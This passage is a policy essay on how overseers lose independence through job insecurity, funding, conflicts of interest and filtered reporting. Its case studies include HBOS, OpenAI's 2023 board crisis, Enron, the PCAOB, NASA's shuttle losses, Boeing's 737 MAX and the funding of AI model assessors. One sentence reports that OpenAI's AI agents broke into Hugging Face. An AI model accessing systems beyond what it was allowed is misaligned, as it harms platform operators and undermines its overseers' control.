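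The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, illustrates both the strengths and weaknesses of this approach. Its head serves a single fifteen-year term and can't be dismissed by the president. A panel of congressional leaders from both parties is supposed to recommend candidates. The president then nominates one, and the Senate votes.

The last head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) retired at the end of 2025. On 16 November 2026, with his party about to lose control of the Senate, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, deputy director for management at the White House budget office. GAO has repeatedly found that the budget office unlawfully withheld money that Congress had approved. Democrats on the congressional panel that recommends candidates said Republican leaders had never convened it and then gave them less than a day to submit names, according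 to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To ‘Ram Through’ His Ally As Head*. Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator, agreed that the panel had never met. She said she had no objection to Ueland personally but that Congress was ignoring its own law.

Ueland denied that he would be anyone's "lackey". The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury* reports that a committee had yet to vote. His supporters consider the complaints partisan. PJ Media's *Ueland Nomination Will Test Whether Republicans Have It In Them to Confirm* (2026) argues that the president is responsible for filling the vacancy and that Ueland's experience would count in his favour if he were a Democrat. It also welcomes the prospect of a Trump appointee staying in charge through several later administrations.

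PJ Media is right about the effect of a long term in office. Rules against dismissal protect a compliant overseer as much as a stubborn one, so the harder the overseer is to remove, the more the initial appointment matters.

### HBOS and the risk manager who lost his job

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank that needed a rescue in 2008. His job was to check whether the bank's businesses followed the rules of its regulator, the Financial Services Authority. The bank dismissed him in 2004.

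Moore made his account public in February 2009, in evidence to a parliamentary committee. He said he had told the board that the bank was growing too fast, that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls, and that staff found it hard to challenge management. Moore said the chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him for this and made the decision alone. The bank then gave the top risk job to a manager from sales who, according to Moore, had never worked in risk management.

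HBOS denied all of this. It said that Moore had lost his post in a reorganisation and that an inquiry had found no merit in his allegations. The bank had commissioned that inquiry from KPMG, its own auditor, and the regulator accepted the result. Moore settled his legal claim against the bank, so no tribunal ruled on why he was dismissed. Crosby, who had since become deputy chairman of the regulator, resigned from that position the day after Moore's evidence became public, but maintained that the allegations were wrong.

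The bank whose conduct was in question chose KPMG to investigate and was also one of its audit clients, so outsiders had good reason to doubt KPMG's independence, even if it investigated honestly.

In its 2013 report on the failure of HBOS, *An accident waiting to happen*, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that the central risk function had low standing compared with the divisions it was meant to check. Successive risk directors lacked experience in risk management and knew that their next promotion would come from elsewhere in the bank. These findings support Moore's general complaint about the risk function, but they don't establish why he lost his job. Keeping him might not have saved HBOS either, because many of the losses came from lending to companies, and he had focused heavily on sales practices.

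An overseer's promotion prospects matter as much as the risk of dismissal. A risk director who hopes to run a sales division in three years has a reason to please the executives who decide promotions, even if nobody threatens him. A rule that he can be removed only for cause wouldn't help, because nobody would be trying to remove him.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's overseer, its nonprofit board, used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it created a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control. The board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Investors couldn't vote the directors out. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied much of OpenAI's computing power, had no seat on the board.

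On Friday 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had been "not consistently candid" with them. They replaced him with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman then resigned. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

On Saturday investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back. Employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale was now in doubt. A senior executive told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, which left them without a concrete reason for it.

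Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday for talks, which failed. The directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

By Monday most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The signatories said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal the previous Friday.

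Late on Tuesday the directors gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Microsoft later received a non-voting seat.

Nobody had the legal power to overrule the board. But the directors needed researchers and computers to build and run models, and they were about to lose both along with Altman, whom they had dismissed. Microsoft's offer also made the staff's threat to leave believable, since they could do so without going a month unpaid. Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority fits, although in their model the board loses real authority because it knows less than management. OpenAI's directors lost it because they couldn't keep the company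 running without the people who had sided with Altman.

It is not certain what the directors were trying to stop. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its authority, and that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety. The people who commissioned that review owed their seats to the old board's defeat, so it has some of the same weakness as KPMG's. But the old directors never published a detailed case at the time. Some of the staff might have sided with them if they had, so it is unclear how much of the defeat came from weak leverage and how much from poor explanation.

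### Comparing the cases

| | Inspectors general | Paul Moore at HBOS | OpenAI's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection in place | Senate consent to appointments, and notice to Congress with reasons | A legal claim after dismissal, and a regulator he could approach | Directors whom investors could not remove, with power over the chief executive |
| Protection missing | For-cause removal | An independent body whose consent the chief executive needed | Staff and computing that did not depend on the chief executive's supporters |
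| What happened to the protection | The president ignored the notice rule, and the court did not reinstate anyone | A settlement ended the claim, and the regulator accepted the bank's inquiry | The board used its power lawfully and then reversed itself |

The inspectors general are the only case here in which a superior ignored a clear legal protection, and as of July 2026 he had faced no penalty for it. Moore might have benefited from a rule that the chief executive needed the non-executive directors' consent to dismiss him, provided they were willing to resist. That rule would not have helped OpenAI's directors, because they were already at the top of the hierarchy.

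Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposes giving AI companies' safety teams the kind of protection that independent agencies used to have. The board would ratify appointments and shield team members from removal. He recognises the objection that such teams slow down decisions, which is close to the argument that later prevailed in *Slaughter*. But he thinks the objection has less force in a company, because a president is supposed to serve the public and has to face voters, whereas an AI company's executives also have to make a profit and the public can't vote them out.

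That reply seems right but incomplete. A company's protections usually last only as long as its board wants to keep them. The directors who guaranteed a safety team's jobs on 16 November 2023 could have been gone by 22 November, and the new board could have changed the rules.

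## Who pays for the overseer

Guaranteed jobs wouldn't be enough to make a safety team independent. The team also needs computing time, equipment and colleagues, and whoever approves the money for these can limit what it finds without dismissing anyone. An outside firm is even more exposed, because a client can in effect dismiss it by no longer paying.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy-trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after overstating its profits and keeping large debts off its books. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and, as the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported, another $27 million for consulting.

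If Andersen had refused to approve Enron's accounts, it would have risked losing the consulting work as well as the audit. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the newspaper, "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client." In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. According to their notes, they considered the company's aggressive accounting and also the possibility that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. They decided to keep it. A month later Andersen took Carl Bass off Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass was an internal specialist who had objected to some of the company's accounting.

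If Andersen kept 20% of its fees as profit and expected five more years of work, Enron was worth $52 million to it. If refusing to approve the accounts raised the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, an honest refusal would have cost Andersen $15.6 million on average. If Andersen had earned only the audit fee, the average loss would have been $7.5 million. The profit margin and the probability are invented, but this rough calculation shows that a ban on consulting would have removed only about half of the expected loss from refusing.

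Andersen also had good reason to be strict. Enron brought in less than 1% of its roughly $9 billion in annual worldwide revenue, while a scandal could destroy the firm, as this one did. But the partner in charge of the Enron audit had far more to lose than the average partner if Enron left, and he dealt with its managers every week. A firm's concern for its reputation protects the public only if that concern determines how its auditors act.

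How much the fees affected Andersen's judgement is uncertain. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. The Congressional Research Service (2002) left open whether consulting had compromised the audit, and Antle said at the time that there wasn't enough information to tell. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had withheld documents from the auditors, which would have hindered even a firm with no consulting contract.

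### What Congress changed

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. At a listed company, the audit committee, a group of directors who aren't managers, now hires the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work. The Act bars auditors from selling their audit clients certain other services, including bookkeeping, the design of accounting systems and internal audit. Andersen had done internal audit work for Enron as well as auditing it, so it was partly checking its own work. The committee must approve in advance any service the Act still allows. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over after five years, and an audit firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked for the firm on that company's audit in the previous year.

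Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the company still pays its auditor, but directors rather than managers choose the auditor and set its fee. This helps only if the directors want a strict audit. Enron already had an audit committee made up of directors before the law passed. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, criticised the board for letting Andersen do consulting and internal audit work while it was the outside auditor.

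### A levy for the audit regulator

The Act went further with the people who check the auditors. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. The board is funded mainly by an annual levy that listed companies and broker-dealers must pay even if they dislike its work. Audit firms don't hire the board, so they can't drop it over an inspection they dislike.

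The levy gives the PCAOB much less protection from the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, approves both the budget and the levy. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the PCAOB first describes its plans to the SEC, which replies with guidance. The PCAOB then submits a draft budget, receives comments, adopts a final version and sends it back for approval. Automatic cuts to federal spending also apply to the PCAOB. The White House budget office decided that the PCAOB had to hold back $20.6 million of its 2026 budget, although it could use the $22.8 million it had held back the year before.

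In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that would have ended the PCAOB's funding and moved its work to the SEC. The Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* reports that the Senate's parliamentarian blocked the provision because it changed policy rather than the budget. After that ruling, the provision would have needed 60 votes in the Senate instead of a simple majority.

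That December the PCAOB voted unanimously to cut its budget and shrink its workforce (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). The SEC (2026) approved the new budget in January. The budget fell from $399.7 million to $362.1 million and the levy from $374.9 million to $306.0 million. The chair's pay fell by 52% and the other members' by 42%. Eight days after approving the budget, the SEC appointed a new chair and three new members to the five-seat board. The new chair, Jim Logothetis, had spent forty years at EY, one of the large firms the PCAOB inspects.

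Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, called the levy a tax on companies and said that control of the budget was a check on the PCAOB's considerable power over audit firms. His objection to the levy has some merit, since the PCAOB's chair had earned $672,676 a year, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026), well above the US president's salary. The budget cut was also smaller than it looked, at 3.7% of the PCAOB's expected 2025 spending, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*.

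But high pay was partly meant to attract experts from the audit industry. An official who earns half as much has more reason to think about her next job, and many of the best-paid jobs are at the firms she inspects.

In March 2026 the SEC advertised jobs in a new group to investigate auditors. The National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) describes this as a possible sign that the SEC will become the main enforcer. The SEC's chief accountant argued for a larger SEC role on the grounds that the PCAOB must keep its cases confidential until they end, so audit firms drag them out. Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reports that in August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. These changes don't prove that inspections have become weaker, but they do show that a levy can free an overseer from the firms it inspects while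 politicians still control its budget, its leadership and whether it exists.

### The Gujarat experiment

Four economists tested how paying auditors differently affected pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, a comparison nobody can make for the Enron audit. Industrial plants in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

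*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator at 473 plants. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, plants no longer picked their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a flat fee, high enough to cover real measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. According to EPIC's summary of the experiment, which has the same title, the auditors knew that these re-checks might come but not when. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

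Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot). The re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the legal limit, where an auditor would put an invented number to make it look plausible.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread among plants, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. This evidence is unusually strong because random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups of plants differed in some other important way.

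The experiment can't show which change made the difference, because the new system took the choice of auditor away from the plant, changed who paid, fixed the fee at a workable level and added re-checks all at once. Auditors may have become honest because the plant could no longer fire them, or because they feared the engineers' re-checks, which in that case might have worked even with the plants still paying. The accuracy bonus came only in the second year, so it can't explain any improvement before then. To separate the effects of the other changes, researchers would need more groups, such as one with central payment but no re-checks.

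If re-checks caused most of the reform's improvement, a central fund without them would disappoint. Re-checks also suit pollution better than AI. An engineer can measure the same chimney a few days later and compare the numbers. A second team can repeat an AI assessor's test too, but two teams that find nothing still haven't shown that the model is safe. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants to share among its auditors, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so an assessor would soon be assigned the same company again.

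### Cutting a public overseer's staff

A public overseer doesn't depend on clients for its income, but someone still approves its budget. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions before the US military buys them in quantity. The military services run the tests, while DOT&E approves their test plans and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress.

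In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, replied that the smaller office might be unable to oversee major programmes properly, which could put troops at risk and waste public money. Press reports linked the decision to the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's missile-defence project, but the link remains unproven.

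Hegseth's explanation could be right, since most large offices do some work nobody would miss and the services have their own testers. But those testers belong to organisations that want the weapons, which is why Congress created a separate office. The defence secretary is also in charge of both DOT&E and the people who buy the weapons. He left the office's legal duties unchanged, but if checking one programme properly takes two people a year, 94 people can check 47 programmes and 46 can check 23. The rest get a quicker check or none, and an outsider reading the office's reports may have trouble telling which.

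### Meta's Oversight Board and its trust

A trust is another way to separate an overseer from the company that pays for it. Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post on Facebook and Instagram. In 2019 the company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so it couldn't take the money back. Meta expected this to last about six years, or roughly $22 million a year. In 2022 it added $150 million.

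Because Meta's funding of the Oversight Board is irrevocable, Meta can't punish the Board for an unwelcome decision by demanding its money back. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends that AI companies fund their overseers irrevocably for this reason. Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the Board, so their favorable view of it is to be expected, though they call it a work in progress.

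The protection weakens as the money runs down. A board with five years of funding in the bank can ignore Meta's displeasure, but one with eight months left needs Meta to pay again. Renewable terms of office have the same weakness, except that they put one person up for renewal rather than the whole institution.

Meta also kept the power to appoint the trustees, who approve the Oversight Board's budget and formally appoint its members. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision on content. Meta must obey rulings on whether a particular post stays up, but it can reject the Oversight Board's broader recommendations. By the Oversight Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of more than 300 recommendations, in whole or in part. Meta writes the rules for users, and in January 2025 it loosened those on hateful speech and announced the end of its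 fact-checking programme in the United States. The Oversight Board later criticised the company for acting hastily but could not stop the changes.

The table compares this arrangement with the PCAOB's levy and the central fund in Gujarat.

| | Levy (PCAOB) | Pool that assigns auditors (Gujarat) | Irrevocable trust (Oversight Board) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Listed companies and broker-dealers | A central fund | Meta |
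| What the overseen body can't do | Withhold money after a bad inspection | Choose or pay its own auditor | Take back money already given |
| Who can still squeeze the overseer | The SEC and Congress | Whoever runs the pool | Meta, when the money runs low |
| Evidence that it improves oversight | No comparison with a similar regulator funded another way | A randomised experiment, with several changes at once | The Oversight Board's own record, with no comparison |

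A pool does the most to separate auditors from the companies they audit, because a company neither chooses its auditor nor pays it directly. It also requires a great deal of trust in the people who run it. If the largest companies control the pool, they can jointly favour agreeable auditors. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run a pool for AI assessments, with companies paying in and having a say but not choosing their assessors.

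### The money behind AI assessors

AI developers mostly choose their own outside assessors, and there is no settled rule on who should pay them. The model-testing nonprofit METR refuses payment for its evaluations. In August 2026 OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to examine how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR took no money for that work either, CNBC (2026) reported in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

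Donors pay instead. That August METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for the whole of 2024. The figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years, but METR is clearly much richer than it was. It still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Donors can also change their minds, but relying on a few large ones is probably safer for an assessor than relying on developers, provided the donors don't have a stake in the developers.

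METR refuses fees but still has something to lose. In *Featured Research*, it acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access to models and free use of them. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR said that receiving these benefits "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". In Tirole's terms, the developer can openly offer something other than cash. If an unpaid assessor loses access to unreleased models, it keeps its donations but can no longer do the work that attracted them.

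Commercial assessors need income, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described an auditor's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models do professional tasks, raised $40 million from investors in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Investors expect growth, and if much of that growth has to come from AI developers, a harsh report could cost the company more than one fee.

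The closest parallel to Andersen is at Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside the company as embedded assessors. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the work. Accenture also has a separate agreement with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in other companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest, and Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's questions. Coincidentally, Accenture began as Andersen's consulting business, though it split from Andersen before Enron collapsed.

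Accenture is so large that a single assessment contract can hardly matter to it. The other agreement might, because Accenture would find it harder to promote Anthropic's tools if its own assessors had just published an alarming report about them. Sarbanes-Oxley deals with this sort of problem by barring some services and requiring independent directors to approve the others. Anthropic has acknowledged the broader problem, saying that it was paying because the work was urgent and that in the long run the money should come from a pool or from governments. It was also discussing trials with METR and other nonprofits that would use their own funds.

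Some conflicts of interest concern individuals rather than firms. Many people who know how to test advanced models learned to do so at the companies that build them, and may still own shares they can't yet sell. Suppose a former employee has $2 million in a developer's shares and finds a hazard that, if reported, would delay a major release and lower the share price by 5%. Reporting it would cost her $100,000, even if her new employer takes no money from developers. An assessor who hopes to join the developer next year also has a reason to avoid upsetting it, much like the risk directors at HBOS who expected their next promotion to come from another part of the bank.

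Selling the shares, or transferring them to someone who can't sit on the assessment team, would deal with the first conflict where the developer allows it. The second is harder to remove. A two-year ban on assessors joining any company they have assessed would make sense, but it might put off good researchers in a field with only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers already. Several assessors have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that calls for them to disclose conflicts of interest. Readers can then discount a report by someone with $2 million in shares, but they still can't tell how the shares affected what she wrote.

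## What the overseer is told, and by whom

An overseer with a secure job and its own budget can still fail, because it can act only on what it is told. Most news of a problem passes through several people before it reaches the overseer, and each of them may have a reason to leave something out.

Suppose an engineer's warning has to pass through four managers to reach the person who could stop a project. If each manager passes on 80% of the warnings they receive, about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) reach that person. The figures are invented, but most warnings could be lost this way even when each manager passes on most of them.

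Managers can leave a warning out of their reports, pass it on in milder words, or promise an answer that will come only after the decision is made. They can also reclassify the problem as routine, or reverse the burden of proof so that whoever raised the warning has to show there is a danger. NASA managers did all of these things before the agency lost two space shuttles, and two public inquiries recorded how.

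### Filtering and softening before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets failed and hot gas burned through. The evening before the launch, staff at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which built them, and nobody thought to invite anyone from the safety staff. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* discusses oversight in a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program".

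Marshall was supposed to report booster problems to the shuttle programme office at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Until 1983 it had to report every problem with flight-critical hardware. A revision that year limited the duty to parts that different projects shared and to the places where their hardware met, so Marshall no longer had to report flight safety problems or trends. Johnson's own director of safety had requested the change, and later said he had wanted to streamline a system that was no longer productive. In 1984 and 1985 none of Marshall's monthly problem reports went to the programme's managers in Houston.

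Those reports would have helped them see a trend. In the first nine shuttle flights, NASA found one O-ring problem in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half the missions had one. Marshall's head of quality assurance told the Commission that the data "jumps off the page" once somebody assembles it, but nobody had. In 1985 an O-ring in another joint eroded by 0.171 inches, when reviewers had expected 0.070 at most. Marshall then placed a formal launch constraint on the next six flights, meaning that it considered the problem serious enough to justify not launching. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell Houston about the constraint, but Marshall told neither Houston nor headquarters.

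The Commission found that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally (Los Angeles Times, 1986). They need not have had a bad motive, since people usually look more competent when they bring their boss solved problems rather than unsolved ones.

The reports that did reach headquarters understated the problem. In July 1985 Jesse Moore, the official in charge of space flight, heard that O-rings had eroded on a flight in April. Booster staff proposed raising the pressure in a leak test to 200 pounds per square inch, and Moore left the meeting believing the matter was closed. Nobody told him that Marshall had already been using that pressure for as long as the problems had been frequent. The higher pressure was probably blowing holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings from hot gas, so the proposed remedy was a likely cause of the damage. The Rogers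 Commission concluded that nobody had deceived Moore on purpose, but that he had been "obviously misled". It also found that NASA minimised the joint problems in briefings as the problems grew more serious.

Softening can be harder to notice than filtering. A superior who hears nothing for months may start asking questions, but one who hears about a problem together with its solution has little reason to.

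### How foam became routine

Seventeen years later, on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit its left wing. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

NASA had known about falling foam since the first shuttle flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the original design rules didn't allow the tank to shed debris. On that first flight, in 1981, debris damage forced NASA to replace more than 300 of the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had known about the debris in advance. But Columbia landed safely, as did the shuttles on later flights that lost foam, and staff came to treat the strikes as a familiar maintenance problem. After one large loss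 in 1992, one NASA office closed the case as an "accepted flight risk" and another closed it as no safety issue, and either decision allowed the next shuttle to fly.

They were confident largely because nothing had gone wrong yet. The foam that hit Columbia came from a ramp near the front of the tank, which had shed pieces on at least six earlier flights. Even if each of those losses had a one-in-seven chance of destroying the shuttle, all six flights would have ended safely (6/7)⁶ ≈ 40% of the time, so six safe landings were weak evidence that the foam was harmless. NASA hadn't noticed two of the six losses until the investigators had it review its old pictures.

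The sixth loss was in October 2002, three months before Columbia's last launch. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying it as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have obliged NASA to fix the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. NASA had given every earlier ramp loss it knew of that classification. This time a panel chaired by the shuttle programme manager declined, and asked the fuel tank project to find the cause and report back by 5 December, although the next launch was due on 10 November. The deadline then slipped until after Columbia's planned return, so NASA had scheduled two flights before the answer was due. The delay meant the flights could go ahead without anyone on the panel having to reject the warning. An AI developer can do much the same by releasing a model and promising to finish the safety tests afterwards.

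### Who has to prove what

While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. Without the pictures that might have revealed damage, the engineers then had to show that the foam strike had endangered the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this the reverse of what a good safety organisation does, which is to demand proof that an operation is safe.

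The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, because whoever carries it loses every case that the evidence can't settle. A manager who puts it on the safety staff therefore wins most arguments about new hazards, whether or not the manager is right. Managers can't carry the whole burden either, since nobody can prove that a shuttle or an AI model is perfectly safe. A workable rule has to set in advance how much evidence is enough.

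The engineers' analysis also got shorter as it moved up the hierarchy. They gave a mid-level group a 40-minute briefing, already cut to fit the schedule, and the mission's senior managers got a three-minute version. One slide had a title suggesting that the engineers' model erred on the side of caution. A line near the bottom gave the foam's size as about 640 times that of the pieces used to test the model, a figure that later analysis reduced to about 400. Emails in which worried engineers at two NASA centres discussed the strike never reached the senior managers.

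Some managers later said that nothing could have saved the crew. The investigators disagreed and described a rescue or repair that might have worked if NASA had discovered the damage in time.

### Safety staff paid by the programme

NASA had safety staff on both occasions, but they were mostly silent. In 1986 Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the hardware. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety across the agency. Of his 20 staff, one spent 25% of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%.

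The Rogers Commission blamed the lack of independence as well as staff cuts. It recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's top official, the administrator, and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA opened the office in July 1986 but didn't give its head that authority, and safety staff elsewhere in the agency still got their funding from the programmes they checked. Congress's auditors recommended central funding in 1990, but NASA still hadn't adopted it by 2003.

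By the time of the Columbia accident, shuttle managers "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, and how much they could buy depended on their budget. One safety official at Johnson held four roles at once. He advised the shuttle's manager on safety and ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he was reviewing his own work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought cost and schedule pressure could affect such staff without anybody intending it. Safety staff also couldn't do detailed analysis of their own, so in a meeting they could either approve the programme's calculations or argue against people who nearly always had more information.

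The investigators recommended a technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would be responsible for the technical requirements and be the only body that could waive them. It would also decide what counts as an anomaly, so the shuttle programme could not have declined to classify the October foam loss as one. The investigators also recommended putting all shuttle safety staff under the headquarters safety office and giving that office its own resources.

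Their models included the US Navy's submarine programmes and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks the Air Force's rockets before launch. Rockets it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the figures come from a briefing at the corporation's own forum, and the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

By April 2005, NASA officials said they had set up the technical authority, an independently funded body to enforce technical requirements and verify launch readiness, according to Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005). Senior specialists held "warrants" over particular systems or disciplines and drew on central funding. On questions of human safety they had the same standing as programme managers, and either side could take a disagreement to headquarters.

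Members of the group that monitored the reforms disagreed about how much had changed. Seven of them wrote in August 2005 that many fundamental concerns persisted, in a statement carried by SpaceRef. The group's two chairmen considered the shuttle safer than in 2003 and the reforms commendable but imperfect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Seen as Improving but With a Ways to Go*.

In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, replaced the warrants with an authority that ran through the engineering departments of NASA's centres. Engineers set the safety requirements, programme managers had to meet them, and safety staff checked that they had. These chains of command met only in the administrator's office, which was a clear improvement on having them meet under one official at Johnson. But the engineers now enforced requirements on projects they were working on themselves, and the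 administrator also had a launch schedule to meet.

The shuttle flew 22 more times without a fatal accident before it retired in 2011, but that is weak evidence that it had become safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had a 68% chance of completing another 22 without a loss. It had also changed the tank and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so any improvement can't be credited to the reporting lines alone.

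### Boeing's employees and the regulator's signature

At NASA the people being checked paid for the safety staff, while at Boeing the company's employees did much of the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner meets safety rules before it can carry passengers. Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees make many of the necessary findings on the agency's behalf. Boeing has held this authorisation since 2009.

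The FAA delegated work to Boeing engineers long before the newer scheme, but it used to appoint them individually, and they dealt directly with FAA staff. Under the newer scheme, Boeing selected the engineers, who reported to its managers and dealt with the FAA through the company's certification unit. They acted for the FAA, while Boeing decided their pay and promotion. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

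Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't recover. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report in September 2020. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, but it relies heavily on Boeing's internal documents.

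Some warning signs at Boeing were lost in the same ways as at NASA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react in four seconds. Several of the Boeing engineers who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed. In 2017 Boeing found that an alert for disagreeing sensors didn't work on most MAX aircraft. The company decided this didn't affect safety, planned a fix for 2020, and told the FAA only after the first crash.

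It's less clear that delegation caused the crashes. The FAA also failed to follow up on information it did have, and its engineers might have accepted the same mistaken assumption about pilots even if they had done all the work themselves.

### The case for delegation

The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Qualified people would also be hard to find, because those who best understand a new aircraft are usually the ones designing it, and an engineer who leaves to become a full-time inspector gradually falls behind. Defenders of delegation can also point out that US airlines had no fatal passenger crashes from early 2009 to early 2018, during the years when Boeing held its new authorisation. That record has many causes, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that delegation routinely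 fails.

The argument for using the company's engineers would apply at least as strongly to AI, where few government employees have ever trained a large model. But using those engineers doesn't require letting the company control what they tell the regulator.

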